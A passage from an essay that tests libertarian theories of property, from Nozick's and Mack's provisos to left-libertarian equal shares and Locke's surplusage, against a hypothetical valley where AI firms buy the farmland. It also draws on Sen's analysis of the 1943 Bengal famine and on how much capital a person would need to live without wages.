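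Jan Narveson (1998), in *Libertarianism vs. Marxism*, adds that resources aren't "natural" goods at all, because they all take work to use. If so, there is no stock of natural wealth to divide. Edward Feser (2012) relies less on labour, holding that people acquire a thing mainly by being the first to occupy it and that working on it only strengthens their claim. His 2005 article *There Is No Such Thing as an Unjust Initial Acquisition* defends the view in its title, which has an obvious appeal because someone who takes a thing nobody owns seems to rob no one.

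The philosopher Allan Gibbard thought that anyone may eat a wild apple, even though this deprives others of it. But he thought nobody may claim the orchard without other people's consent, because the claim puts them under a new duty to keep out. Eric Mack (1995), in *The Self-Ownership Proviso*, replies that requiring consent is much more plausible when people lose a claim than when they lose a mere liberty. The neighbours were free to pick the apples but never had a claim to them. This may be a good reply about one orchard, but it is less reassuring when the neighbours are losing their liberty to use the last piece of land on Earth.

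Mises Wire argues that nobody could take everything in practice, because acquiring land requires working on each piece, not just announcing a claim. That requirement would not really limit a firm with a million robots, as it would a pioneer with an axe. It also applies only to first claims, and the valley's firms bought their land from farmers. So these theories give the non-owners nothing in the valley, though the non-owners could still acquire unowned land elsewhere if they got there before the robots did.

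### Mack's limit on how owners use their property

Mack wants to restrict owners without giving anyone a claim to a share of their goods. He argues that the powers people own as part of themselves are "world-interactive", as hands are for handling things and a voice is for talking to somebody. His self-ownership proviso therefore forbids owners to use their holdings in ways that severely disable these powers in other people.

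In Mack's examples, Adam disables Zelda without touching her. He fences off each object she is about to use, and each one she turns to instead, or he jams every message she sends to people who want to hear from her. In *Self-ownership and Natural Rights* (First Things), Feser says such an owner respects the letter of self-ownership but not its spirit. He therefore rejects any limit on acquiring property but accepts Mack's limit on using it. Walter Block, a stricter libertarian, attacks that limit.

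The proviso doesn't protect anyone's job. Mack says a person who trains for an academic career and finds too many rivals has no complaint and has to adapt. He sees a violation if many people can't find work despite adapting, but only where government policy is the cause. If an AI undercuts a bookkeeper, she can still do everything she could do before, though nobody will pay her for it.

She has a much better case about the land. If the firms and holdouts together keep her off every field, she has no land to dig or build on, which is very close to what Adam does to Zelda. It doesn't matter that no single firm owns all the land. Mack says separate owners can violate the proviso together, as polluters can when their smoke adds up, although he admits it is hard to say which of them has to change.

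It is less clear what the owners would owe her. Mack denies that she has a claim to any share of resources, so a firm might comply by opening a few fields for people to farm. But if her plot were too small to live on, she would starve and lose all the powers the proviso is meant to protect. The proviso probably has to guarantee at least the chance to grow enough food.

This would improve on Nozick's proviso if it didn't depend on how many people the valley could feed in its wild state. Mack warns against using concrete features of the natural world as the baseline, but Rodgers (2021), in *The Role of Nature in the Self-Ownership Proviso*, argues that Mack can't avoid them as much as he hopes. A castaway on a bare rock also has nothing to work with, yet nobody has disabled her. To distinguish her case from the bookkeeper's, we have to know what the land would have offered if nobody had owned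 it, and the owners may then point out that the wild valley could feed only nine people.

Another critique, *The self-ownership proviso* (2018), argues that self-ownership can't justify the constraint. Owning a fishing rod doesn't entitle anyone to a lake, so it's unclear why owning hands should entitle anyone to something to hold. Palomino Flores (2020) objects that a society with collective property could also satisfy Mack's proviso, so the proviso doesn't help to defend private property. This is a problem for libertarians, but it gives the 700 no reason to object to the proviso.

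### Enough to pursue a project

Fabian Wendt thinks people are entitled to more than access. In *Libertarian property rights and the Lockean sufficiency proviso* (The Volokh Conspiracy), he argues that people need to own things because projects like opening a bakery or raising a family require resources they can count on keeping. But people with too few resources can't pursue projects either, so Wendt concludes that anyone who defends property for this reason must also care whether everybody has enough.

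His sufficiency proviso requires the practice of private property to leave everybody with enough to pursue projects, as far as possible without defeating the purpose of owning things. It applies to the practice as a whole, so a hungry resident doesn't have to show which purchase harmed her. Wages, gifts or a basic income would satisfy it just as well as land.

Nozick would see this as a positive right of the kind he thinks people can get only by agreement. Wendt has a decent answer, which is that the non-owners aren't asking the firms to work for them. When told to obey rules that keep them away from food, they reply that the reason for having such rules applies to them too.

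The condition about what is possible causes more trouble. Renting farmland for the 700 would cost the firms $7 million of the $12.5 million they earn from their land, or 56 per cent. Once the 250 sellers had also run out of money, the cost would rise to $9.5 million, or 76 per cent. These figures cover only land for food, and a person needs more than food to pursue a project. Higher rents wouldn't help, because they would raise the cost of the farmland as fast as the firms' income.

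It's hard to see why a 76 per cent levy would undermine the point of property, since an owner who keeps a quarter of a large income can still make plans and carry them out. But Wendt admits that his condition leaves a lot of room for disagreement, and AI firms would have a strong incentive to argue that the levy violates it.

### Cohen's objection to Nozick's baseline

Wendt's proviso guarantees a minimum, but it doesn't explain why the people who got the land first should keep everything above the minimum. Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, raises this question by imagining a world of two people, A and B, who both live off common land. Suppose each gets 10 bushels of wheat a year. (Cohen uses letters instead of numbers.) A then takes so much of the land that B can't live off the rest, and hires B to work for him. A organises the work well, and now gets 15 bushels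 while B gets 11.

Nozick's proviso allows this because B had only 10 bushels before. But suppose B is just as good an organiser. If B had taken the land first, B would have had the 15 and A the 11. Perhaps B held back out of consideration for A. Why should B have to accept a rule of "first come, first served" that rewards A for being more ruthless?

Cohen then gives two harsher versions of the example. In one, B is so much better at organising that both of them would have had more if B had taken the land. In the other, A only claims the land and has B design the whole scheme for the same 11 bushels. A's appropriation still satisfies Nozick's proviso in both versions, because the proviso compares B's position only with what B would have had if the land had stayed in common use.

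Cohen also anticipated the valley's problem. He points out that if people have no property and their labour isn't worth buying, Nozick would have to say that they may die, but "they would have died in the state of nature anyway".

One alternative is to treat the land as jointly owned from the start. B could then veto A's plan and bargain for more than 11 bushels, and the non-owners could have vetoed the sale of the farms. But Cohen accepts that people can do almost nothing without using parts of the world, so under joint ownership they would need everyone's permission for almost everything. If AIs were among the joint owners, any one of them could stop a person from eating. *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition* argues that joint ownership is worse than capitalism, which makes self-ownership equally empty only in the peculiar case where there are two people and one owns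 everything. Self-ownership seems to be equally empty in the valley, even though the valley has 150 owners.

Another possible test compares each person's position with their position under every reasonable alternative. Cohen thinks no economic system could pass it. Suppose Jill gets 8 and Mary gets 6 under one system, while Jill gets 5 and Mary gets 9 under another. Mary can complain about the first and Jill about the second. Cohen suggests Rawls's difference principle might do better, since it requires only that the worst-off people do at least as well as the worst-off would under any other system. The first system passes, because its worst-off person gets 6 and the second's gets 5. The valley would fail if some workable system could feed everybody.

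### Equal shares, and who gets one

*Self-Ownership and World Ownership* (Arneson 2010), which argues against left-libertarianism, defines it as full self-ownership together with a right to own a roughly equal amount of the world's resources. Left-libertarians build this theory on the difference between bodies and land. People seem to have a special claim to their own eyes that nobody initially has to a field, and Cohen noticed that even socialists hesitate at a lottery that would take eyes from the sighted and give them to the blind. According to *Left Libertarianism* (Fried 2015), left-libertarians see their view as the position libertarians abandoned when Spencer changed his mind.

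Philosophers who favor equal shares disagree about what has to be equal. Hillel Steiner would give each person a similar bundle of natural resources. Michael Otsuka and Peter Vallentyne would equalize the opportunity for a good life that each share provides, so someone with a costly disability might get a larger share.

If the land is divided equally, each of the valley's 1,000 people gets 0.3 hectares. A non-owner could feed herself on 0.2 hectares and rent the rest to an AI firm for $5,000 a year, or rent out everything for $15,000. She would no longer need a wage, and her rent would rise with the firms' demand for land.

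This works only if the AIs don't get shares too. An AI that is someone's property doesn't own itself, so a left-libertarian can leave it out. It would be much harder to leave out an AI with a mind and plans of its own, since it made the land no less than the humans did. But AIs can copy themselves, and the valley can't. With rent at $50,000 a hectare, the shares would be:

| AIs with a share | Land per sharer | Rent per sharer |
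|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 hectares | $15,000 a year |
| 500 | 0.2 hectares | $10,000 a year |
| 9,000 | 0.03 hectares | $1,500 a year |
| 999,000 | 3 square metres | $15 a year |

If more than 500 AIs share the land, each human's share is too small to feed her. Higher rents wouldn't help, because the land that grows her food would cost more too. A firm that made 9,000 copies of its AI would get 270 of the 300 hectares without paying anyone for the land.

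If the whole Earth were divided equally among humans and AI copies, the 171 million copies at the top of Epoch AI's estimate for frontier models would cut the share of each of 8.3 billion humans by only 2 per cent. But 8.3 billion copies would halve it, and the theory would allow further dilution.

One could require whoever creates a new sharer to provide its share out of their own. A firm would then gain no land by copying its AI. But if the rule also applied to human parents, a child with many siblings would get much less land than an only child, and a left-libertarian would have to explain why the child deserved less. One could also give identical copies a single share between them, at least until they developed different aims, but they might do so quickly if it got them more land.

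Spencer saw a version of this problem in 1851. He asked what would become of everyone born the year after the land was divided once and for all, or of children whose fathers sold their land and wasted the money. That was one reason he wanted society to keep the land and rent it out. Public ownership would stop people from selling their shares, but each person's part of the rent would still shrink as the number of sharers grew.

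Sales are a serious problem even if AIs get nothing at the start. Cohen argues that an equal division of resources won't stay equal, because people differ in talent, luck, patience and willingness to take risks. AIs that could own property would probably be more talented and more patient than any human, so they could soon buy many of the plots that people had received.

### Owning nothing but oneself

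Spafford draws a more radical conclusion from a proviso with two conditions. First, a person's claim to an unowned thing succeeds only if everyone obeying it would leave nobody worse off than if the claimant had never existed. Second, this must remain true if the claimant later waives some parts of the claim and enforces others.

He illustrates the condition about waiving with an explorer who claims a waterfall. A hiker wants to swim there every morning, not knowing that her sunscreen would make the only drinking water taste of soap forever. If the explorer keeps her out altogether, she is better off, since she would rather never swim than drink soapy water. But the explorer could allow one swim and forbid the rest, leaving her with soapy water for life and only one swim. The claim fails because ownership would give the explorer this power, even if he would never use it.

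Almost any owner could likewise enforce only the rules that hurt others most, so Spafford concludes that practically nobody owns any external thing. The obvious reply is to give owners weaker rights that they can't waive selectively. Spafford answers that these rights might be too weak for anything libertarians want from property.

People do own their bodies on his view. If P needs both her kidneys and Q needs one of them, P's claim to keep them leaves Q no worse off than if P had never existed, since then there would have been no kidney to take. An AI's claim to the chips it runs on might not pass the same test, because if the AI had never existed, the chips might still have been there for someone else to use.

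In the valley, neither the firms nor the 50 holdouts would own land, so the non-owners could plant crops in any field. But the robots could use any field too, and they would install their solar panels faster. Spafford avoids a free-for-all with a separate egalitarian principle about who may use what, under which people shouldn't be worse off through no fault of their own. If AIs count as people under that principle, humans again have to share with every AI copy.

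### What the 700 would get

These theories give a non-owner very different claims, and counting AIs as people changes some of them a great deal:

| Theory | What a non-owner can claim | If AIs count as people |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Unowned land that she works first | AIs can claim it too, and get there sooner |
| Nozick's proviso | From 22 calories a day to a basic living, depending on the reading | Little change, as the comparison is with a world without AIs |
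| Mack's proviso | Some access to land, probably enough to grow food | AIs need access too |
| Wendt's sufficiency proviso | Enough to pursue projects, unless this undermines property | Providing enough for everyone may become impossible |
| Equal shares | 0.3 hectares, or $15,000 a year | Less than her food needs, once more than 500 AIs have shares |
| Spafford | Fair use of land that nobody owns | Her fair use shrinks with every copy |

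Equal shares look far better for the 700 than Wendt's minimum if only humans get a share. If a few thousand AIs also get shares, Wendt's minimum is worth more to the 700, as long as someone can still pay for it.

The holdouts would rank the theories differently. Under equal shares, a holdout who refused to sell her one-hectare farm has 0.7 hectares more than her share and owes the other residents $35,000 a year for it. If she can't earn that from wheat, she has to give up most of the farm.

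## Starvation without rights violations, and exceptions for catastrophe

A hungry resident of the valley might claim a right to life without relying on any of these theories of property. If the firms may not kill her, it seems odd that they may let her die next to a full granary.

Nozick rejected a similar argument from the novelist Ayn Rand. Rand derived property rights from the right to life, because people need physical things to live. Nozick replied that other people may already have rights over those things. At most, a right to life lets a person have what she needs if having it violates nobody else's rights, so we need a theory of property before we can apply a right to life. If the grain really belongs to the firm, the resident's right to life forbids the firm to poison her but doesn't entitle her to the grain.

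Rothbard, in *The Ethics of Liberty*, applied the same reasoning to parents. They may not kill or injure their child, but the law may not make them feed it, since that would force them to act for someone else's benefit. He treated their moral duty as a separate question. Some libertarians find this unacceptable. *Defending the Non-Aggression Principle* replies that anyone who accepts guardianship of an infant also accepts an enforceable duty to keep it alive. That duty depends on an adult having agreed to look after the infant, so it doesn't extend to an AI firm that buys farms without agreeing to look after anyone.

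### How people can starve when there is enough food

In *Poverty and Famines*, the economist Amartya Sen (1981) showed how people can starve without anyone breaking the law. He distinguished between some people not having enough food and there not being enough food. He started from what a person owns, including her ability to work, and considered what she could lawfully get by trading it, using it to produce things, or claiming state benefits. If she can't get enough food in these ways, she will starve unless somebody gives her some or she steals it.

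For a person with only one thing to sell, the most food she can get is

*F* = *q* × *p* / *r*

where *q* is the amount she can sell, *p* is its price and *r* is the price of food. A fruit picker who works ten hours at $0.50 an hour, when a loaf costs $2, can buy two and a half loaves. If her wage halves and the price of bread doubles, she can buy five eighths of a loaf, even if the bakeries are as full as before.

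People who grow their own food are safer from price changes, though a bad harvest can ruin them. Sen calls their position "trade-independent security". The valley's 50 holdouts have this security, unlike the 700 non-owners. Sen thought a society was most vulnerable to famine when many people had come to depend on wages alone but the state didn't yet support those who lost them. In his view, social security prevents famine in rich countries with high unemployment, and high average incomes alone would not be enough.

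Sen uses "entitlement" to mean what a society's laws let people have, while Nozick uses it to mean what they may justly have. So a famine in which everyone obeys the law is a counterexample to Nozick's confidence in markets only if the owners also hold their property justly.

### Bengal in 1943

Sen's main example is the 1943 famine in Bengal, then a province of British India. The official Famine Inquiry Commission estimated that about 1.5 million people died. Sen calculates that the Commission's method gives about 3 million, and Osmani, in *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*, gives 2 to 3 million. Many people starved, and epidemics of cholera, malaria and smallpox killed many who had survived the worst of the hunger.

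The Commission blamed a serious shortage of rice. A cyclone and a fungal disease had damaged the winter crop of 1942, and Japan had occupied Burma, which used to export rice to Bengal. But by the Commission's own figures, the rice supply in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 per cent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. After adding wheat and allowing for population growth, Sen found there was about 9 per cent more food per person in 1943 than in 1941.

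Prices rose anyway. The government was paying for the war partly by printing money, and soldiers, construction workers and people in war industries had more to spend. Traders and farmers then held rice back because they expected it to get dearer. The wholesale price in Calcutta went from about 14 rupees a maund (37 kilograms) in December 1942 to 37 rupees the following August. Farm labourers' wages rose much less. Sen's figures for unskilled men around Bolpur, in the west of the province, set December 1941 at 100:

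| Month | Price of rice | Daily wage | Rice that a day's wage could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| November 1942 | 221 | 84 | 38 |
| May 1943 | 557 | 135 | 24 |
| August 1943 | 536 | 168 | 31 |
| December 1943 | 236 | 186 | 79 |

A day's wage bought about 2.5 kilograms of rice at the start and 0.6 kilograms in May 1943. The man who earned it might have a family to feed and no work the next day. Other trades suffered because hungry people stopped buying what they sold. By that summer, a barber in Bolpur got less than a fifth as much rice for a haircut as he had in 1941.

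People who grew rice did much better, including sharecroppers, who owned no land but were paid with a share of the crop. A survey of five villages in the Faridpur district found that 52 per cent of farm labourers' families became destitute, compared with 18 per cent of families who farmed as peasants or sharecroppers. The famine wiped out 40 per cent of the labourers' families and 6 per cent of the farming families.

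Meanwhile, schemes run by employers and the government guaranteed food to more than a million workers in Calcutta and their dependants. Starving villagers walked to the city, and some died in front of well-stocked food shops protected by the state. Sen remarks that starvation deaths "can reflect legality with a vengeance".

### Was there really enough rice?

Sen's figures for the food supply are the most disputed part of his account. The governor of Bengal himself complained in October 1943 that all the statistics were dubious. The Commission thought that much less rice was left over from earlier harvests than in 1941, but nobody had measured those stocks. Sen looked instead at the average supply over two and three years and found no sign of a build-up to a famine. The economist Mohiuddin Alamgir objected that severe shortages in particular districts and months do not show up in a yearly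 total. Sen answered that his theory predicts that rice will leave the villages for richer buyers in the city. More recently, the historian Mark Tauger has used results from rice research stations to argue that the fungus destroyed much more of the 1942 crop than the official figures suggest.

If Tauger is right, Bengal had less food to share out, but that alone wouldn't explain why labourers were so much more likely to die than nearby sharecroppers. The comparison with the valley also doesn't depend on Sen's supply figures, because the firms have bought five sixths of the valley's farmland, and local food production will collapse if they cover it with solar panels.

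A better libertarian objection is that the state caused much of the disaster. Besides printing money, it removed boats that could carry more than ten people from much of the province to keep the Japanese army from using them, which deprived many fishermen of their living. Indian provinces banned exports of rice to each other. A maund of winter rice cost 14 rupees in Bengal and about 6 in neighbouring Orissa, so without the bans merchants would have had a strong reason to move rice to Bengal. The British government also refused most of the shipping that India requested to import 600,000 tons of wheat.

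Free trade might have saved many lives in Bengal, though perhaps at the expense of poor people elsewhere. When the Indian government allowed it across the east of the country in May 1943, prices in the neighbouring provinces soon reached their legal maximum, and the experiment ended in July. Nozick would not have accepted the boat removals, or land titles that went back to conquest, so he could deny that Bengal was a free market in his sense. Guarded property and ordinary buying and selling did determine who ate, and people with only their labour to sell were the last to get food. Bengal is much better evidence for this mechanism than for the claim that a free market would trigger it.

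Sen calls the Bengal famine a "boom famine" because one group's prosperity left another hungry. AIs that bid up the price of land and energy would have the same effect, but the valley's labourers would be worse off in one respect, because Bengal still needed people to bring in the harvest. The rice crop at the end of 1943 was the province's largest ever, and by December a day's wage bought more than three times as much rice as in May. If robots bring in the harvest, another good crop won't restore the labourers' wages.

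### Catastrophe as an exception

Nozick left open whether side-constraints might be violated to avert "catastrophic moral horror". A famine on the scale of Bengal's is an obvious candidate for such a horror, but he didn't say how many deaths would be enough.

Nozick distinguished this kind of exception from his proviso. When a catastrophe overrides a right, the right still exists and leaves a "trace", presumably including a duty to compensate the owner. Under the proviso, the owner of the last water hole has no such right, so there is nothing to override. Nozick preferred to rely on the proviso because it is part of the theory of property, and he suspected that overriding was ad hoc. But the proviso may entitle a hungry resident to only 22 calories a day, and then she would have to rely on the exception for catastrophe.

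One critic thinks exceptions should apply well short of catastrophe. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that Nozick moves without justification from claiming that something holds "to some extent" to claiming that it holds "entirely". If his arguments support only constraints that hold to some extent, a single person's need could outweigh a firm's claim to its grain if that person would otherwise die.

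### Locke on the rich and the starving

Locke held that the starving have a claim to other people's surplus. In section 42 of his *First Treatise*, quoted in Pomona College's *Social & Political Philosophy*, he wrote that God gave a needy person "a right to the surplusage" of his brother's goods, so nobody can justly have power over another person's life by owning land or possessions. In his view, honest work and inheritance give people a title to what they have, but charity gives a person with "no means to subsist otherwise" a title to as much of someone else's plenty as will keep him from extreme want. In the next lines, also quoted there, Locke compares a rich man who withholds food to make someone his vassal with a robber who holds a dagger to his victim's throat and offers him death or slavery.

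The last comparison conflicts with Nozick's view of voluntary agreement. If an AI firm offered a starving resident food if she agreed to obey it for life, Nozick would ask only whether the firm had a right to withhold the food, and Locke would say it had no such right.

Scholars disagree about whether Locke meant that the poor hold a right or only that the rich have a duty. A defender of the firms could add that the passage rests on a gift from God. But Locke's case for private property also depends on the idea that people needn't starve when there is plenty. In an essay published by Liberty Fund (2013), Mack explains that Locke considered whether people might need everybody's consent before taking anything from nature. They could never get it, so they would all have to starve amid plenty, and Locke concluded that morality can't require that. It would be strange to use this premise to justify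 private property and then drop it when private property leaves people starving.

An AI's "surplusage" is harder to define than that of a rich man with more bread than he can eat, because an AI firm can always find a use for more electricity. The problem gets worse if AIs count as people. In Korinek's model, machines multiply until the last one added earns only its own upkeep, so most of them would have nothing to spare and only the landowners would have plenty.

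Loren Lomasky, a libertarian philosopher, defends a similar claim without relying on God in *Persons, Rights, and the Moral Community* (1987). He thinks people have rights because they pursue long-term projects and need others to leave them room to do so. Being left alone is enough for most people, but someone who can't survive on her own efforts gains little from a system of non-interference alone and has little reason to go along with it. Lomasky therefore concludes that she has a right to basic support from people who have more than they need for their own projects, provided she can't get it any other way. Like Wendt's sufficiency proviso, this right would cover the 700 non-owners. But Lomasky regarded such cases as exceptional, because he assumed that nearly everyone could earn a living.

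### The cabin in the storm

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the best-known example of an emergency that justifies taking someone's property. A hiker caught in a blizzard finds a locked cabin. He breaks in, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought the hiker is justified in doing this but still infringes the owner's rights and owes compensation.

In *Specifying Absolute Rights*, Shafer-Landau argues that the hiker doesn't infringe the owner's rights. If the owner had an exclusive right to the cabin, others would have a duty to keep out, and it would be wrong for the hiker to go in. Since it isn't wrong, Shafer-Landau concludes that the owner's right never covered emergencies like this one. Nozick treats the water hole in a similar way. Judith Jarvis Thomson had objected that we would then have to decide whether the hiker may enter before we could say what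 the right was, so the right wouldn't explain anything. Shafer-Landau replies that a right might come with a few general exceptions, and that people who think rights can be justifiably infringed also have to decide when an infringement is justified.

Shafer-Landau assumes that even Nozick would call it a catastrophic moral horror if the hiker froze to death on the doorstep out of respect for property. That may be too generous to Nozick, who writes calmly about a researcher refusing to sell a drug that patients need. He was discussing the proviso there, but he probably did not think each patient's death was horrible enough to suspend property rights.

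The law has a similar exception, called the privilege of necessity. Someone caught in a storm may tie their boat to a stranger's dock, and the dock's owner isn't allowed to push it off, although the boat's owner sometimes has to pay for damage. Graziano (2023) argues that the privilege makes more sense on an older understanding of property than on the modern one, which treats ownership as a set of rights against everyone else.

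Permission to take something is weaker than a claim to receive it. If the hiker is only permitted to break in, the owner might also be permitted to fit a stronger lock. The dock owner, by contrast, has to let the boat stay. The difference would matter a great deal in the valley, because hungry people with only permission to take grain would get little from a warehouse guarded by robots. They would need a rule requiring the robots to let them in.

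### When the emergency doesn't end

A hiker who shelters in a cabin can go home when the weather clears and send the owner a cheque. The valley's non-owners would be hungry again the next day and would have no wages to pay with. The land that feeds one person rents for $10,000 a year, so if the exception required them to compensate the firms for the food they took, each would owe $300,000 after 30 years and be unable to repay it.

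The cabin case also differs because the owner might be the one caught in the next storm. Hikers have a selfish reason to accept a rule that lets strangers use their cabins, and the rule asks little of each of them. An AI would never need anyone's food, so it would lack this reason. The burden would also be much larger, since feeding 8.3 billion people at 0.2 hectares each would take 1.66 billion hectares, roughly an eighth of the Earth's ice-free land, for as long as humans existed.

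The legal scholar Rosser considers a smaller version of this problem by asking what would happen if the privilege of necessity covered people who are hungry or have nowhere to sleep. He suggests that both public and private owners might have to give way to them. He presents this largely as a thought experiment, since courts have usually thought of necessity in terms of storms rather than poverty.

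But a need doesn't get weaker by lasting longer. If the hiker may eat the owner's food on the first night because he would otherwise die, he may surely eat it on the second night for the same reason, and it is hard to see when that permission would end. A larger number of people in need doesn't obviously strengthen the owner's claim either. A billion deaths are worse than one, so it would be perverse to grant the exception to one hiker but withdraw it because too many people need it.

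How much the owner loses does change. Shafer-Landau says that people have to balance all the moral considerations to find out what a right covers, and one of these is the owner's loss. A firm that gives up a few loaves loses almost nothing, while one that must permanently feed its neighbours loses the use of part of its land. It still seems right that people shouldn't starve so that a solar farm can be larger. But a rule that applied every day to an eighth of the world's land would be a permanent right to subsistence rather than an exception to property rights, and a libertarian who accepted it would accept the kind of positive right that Nozick rejected.

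Exceptions for catastrophe also carry a danger, since AIs could use them too. Suppose AIs have moral standing and a power cut would permanently destroy a million of them. By the same reasoning, they could take a field from a landowner who refuses to sell and build a power station on it. A strict rule against taking property would at least protect her field.

### Fewer people in each generation

None of these exceptions applies if nobody is in danger of starving. Suppose everyone in the valley always has enough to eat, but housing gets more expensive each decade, and couples who would have liked three children have one. If each generation is half the size of the one before, the valley's 1,000 residents will be gone after about ten generations. At the same rate, 8.3 billion people would be gone after about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

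It isn't clear whose rights this would violate. Children who are never born don't exist, so they can't have a complaint. Humanity as a whole isn't a person, and Nozick insisted that there are only separate people. *Nozick’s Libertarian Theory of Justice* notes that he restricts justice to duties owed to individuals, which excludes impersonal duties, owed to no one. A duty to ensure that humanity continues looks impersonal. It might be a real duty, but on Nozick's account failing to fulfill it wouldn't be an injustice.

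A defender of Nozick can say that this is how it should be. If every person has a good life and nobody wants more than one child, the last generation has suffered no injustice. A right to humanity's continuation would also have to be held against somebody, and the most obvious way to enforce it would be to make people have children they don't want. The end of humanity could still be a terrible loss, but Nozick's theory only covers what people may force each other to do. People who thought it would be a loss would be free to raise large families, pay for other people's children or put land in trust for them.

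This is a good reply about couples who don't want more children, but it works less well for couples who want them and can't afford them, because those couples are living people with a complaint of their own. If nobody owned the land, a stable population of foragers would have raised about two surviving children per couple. So on the individual reading of Nozick's proviso, a resident who can't afford to feed a child may be worse off than she would have been without private property, even if the firms feed her.

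## Whether humans could live on invested capital

People who own enough can stop working and live on rent, interest and dividends, as many retired people already do. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil relied partly on this when they predicted that most people would prosper even if wages fell below subsistence. Libertarians should like the proposal that humans live this way, because all their income would come from what they own, and nobody would have to claim a positive right or an exception for catastrophe. Whether it works depends on how much people own at the start and how quickly the things they need get more expensive.

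### How much a person needs

Suppose a person's necessities cost *n* a year and their price rises at a rate *p*, while her wealth *W* earns a return *r*. Each year she receives *rW*, but she can't spend all of it. Her wealth has to grow as fast as prices do, or she won't be able to afford the same things later, so she has to reinvest *pW*. The rest must pay for her necessities, which means that *rW* − *pW* = *n*, and therefore

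*W* = *n* / (*r* − *p*)

If necessities cost $20,000 a year and wealth earns 10 per cent, she needs the following amounts (with interest and spending spread evenly over the year):

| Yearly rise in the price of necessities | Wealth needed for lasting support | How long $500,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200,000 | For ever |
| 6% | $500,000 | For ever |
| 8% | $1 million | About 35 years |
| 9% | $2 million | About 29 years |
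| 10% | No amount is enough | 25 years |

High returns don't help if the price of necessities rises almost as fast. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect interest rates in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5 per cent. But a person who earns 50 per cent on her capital while the price of her necessities rises by 49 per cent still needs $2 million.

The formula also assumes a steady return. If a crash halves her $500,000 in the first year, the rest lasts only about 17 years even when prices rise by 6 per cent, and she has no wages to rebuild her savings. For the same reason, Trammell and Patel think a family that spent its fortune could never recover.

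Children raise the amount further. If the number of people living on a fortune doubles every 30 years (about 2.3 per cent growth a year), the fortune has to grow that much faster. At *p* = 6 per cent, each person at the start then needs about $1.2 million instead of $500,000.

### How fast necessities could get more expensive

A single figure for *p* can be misleading, because some necessities get cheaper while others get more expensive. Suppose the $20,000 consists of $10,000 in rent for the land that grows a person's food and $10,000 for everything else. The rent rises by 9 per cent a year, and everything else gets 10 per cent cheaper. After one year her costs have fallen slightly, to $19,900, and if she expects this trend to continue, she will think she can live on $190,000 forever. After 20 years her costs are about $57,000, nearly all of it rent. To be safe, she needed $1 million to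 cover the rent and $50,000 to cover everything else.

Cheap machine-made goods don't always push rents up, however. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models people who buy an automated good and also compete for something in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose a household spends $10,000 a year on machine-made goods and their price halves. If it buys 50% more, it spends $7,500 and has $2,500 more for other things, including land. If it buys three times as much, it spends $15,000 and has $5,000 less for other things. So in the model, rents rise with automation only if total spending on automated goods falls. But the model includes only consumers' bids for land, and the valley's firms would add to demand because they want land for solar panels.

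Rents could also stay low for a long time. Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that goes to owners of natural resources (excluding urban land) at about 5 per cent. That is much less than in the distant past, and there are few signs of a rise. They expect the share to reach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Until something like that begins, a few hundred thousand dollars might support a person quite well.

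### Why land is the surest hedge

Someone who thinks people could live on their investments might add that land always has a price. If a field's rent is *R*, investors expect it to grow at a rate *g*, and the return on investments is *r*, then the field's future rents are worth *R* / (*r* − *g*) today. As *g* approaches *r*, this value rises without limit, and nobody could afford the field. Since fields do sell, investors must expect rents to grow more slowly than *r* in the long run. *Credit Expansion, Land Speculation, and Low-Interest-Rate Policy* (2025) describes a similar argument from standard economic theory, that the return must be higher than the growth rate in a growing economy with land.

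This seems right, but people could still go hungry. Rents could rise faster than *r* for decades before slowing down. Some kinds of savings also earn less than *r*. *Credit Expansion, Land Speculation, and Low-Interest-Rate Policy* notes that American government bonds have usually paid less than the economy's growth rate. If rents grew with the economy, a cautious person living on bonds could fall behind for ever, even if the theory is correct.

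Land can be unaffordable even at a finite price. If the land that grows one person's food rents for $10,000 a year, it costs $250,000 when investors expect rents to rise by 6 per cent a year, and $1 million when they expect 9 per cent. She would need the same amount of capital to rent the land for ever, because the same formula gives both figures. *Land and Infinite Debt Rollover* (2025) applies this formula to farmland in Iowa, where the ratio of land's fundamental value to its rent differs between districts because expected rent growth differs.

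Anyone rich enough to rent land for ever can buy it, and buying is safer. Suppose two people have $250,000 each when everyone expects rents to rise by 6 per cent a year. One buys 0.2 hectares. The other buys shares and rents the same amount of land. If rents then rise by 9 per cent a year, the tenant runs out of money after about 29 years, while the owner can still grow food on her land. If rents rise by only 3 per cent, the tenant ends up richer and the owner's land loses value, but she can still feed herself from it.

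Sinai and Souleles (2005) make this argument about houses in *Owner-Occupied Housing as a Hedge Against Rent Risk*. They show that owning a house protects a family against changes in rent but exposes it to changes in the house's price. Owning becomes less risky the longer the family expects to stay. In an earlier version, they point out that everyone starts life "short" of housing, meaning that they will have to get it at whatever it costs. Everyone also starts life short of food, which they will need for as long as they live.

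The price of land matters more to someone who may have to sell. *Unbalanced Growth and Land Overvaluation* (2023) distinguishes the value of land's future rents from a bubble, which is the extra that buyers pay because they hope to resell. A family that buys at the peak of a bubble and farms the land for a century still gets every harvest, but one that has to sell after five years may lose most of its savings.

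Taxes could force such a sale. If rents are expected to rise by 9 per cent a year, land is worth about 50 times its annual rent, even after a 1 per cent tax on its market value has lowered its price. The tax therefore takes about half the rent. Iowa avoids this by assessing farmland on its productivity and earning capacity, which keeps the tax roughly proportional to rent.

Computer chips are a riskier hedge than land, even though AIs need both. In one of Song's simulations, chips are one input among several, and the income from a fixed stock of them falls from 64 to almost nothing as technology improves. In another, chips set a hard limit on output, demand keeps reaching that limit, and the income from the chips rises from 446 to 607. The owner would have to guess which simulation is more realistic, and she couldn't get food from the chips if she guessed wrong.

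This protection is currently cheap. Trammell and Patel give a price of about $920 an acre for pasture in Montana, so 0.2 hectares costs around $450. A plot that small won't feed anyone in a cold, dry place, but one 20 times as large would still cost less than $10,000. This works only for people who buy before the AIs want the land, and the price would rise if everyone tried to buy at once.

### A growing fortune and a shrinking share

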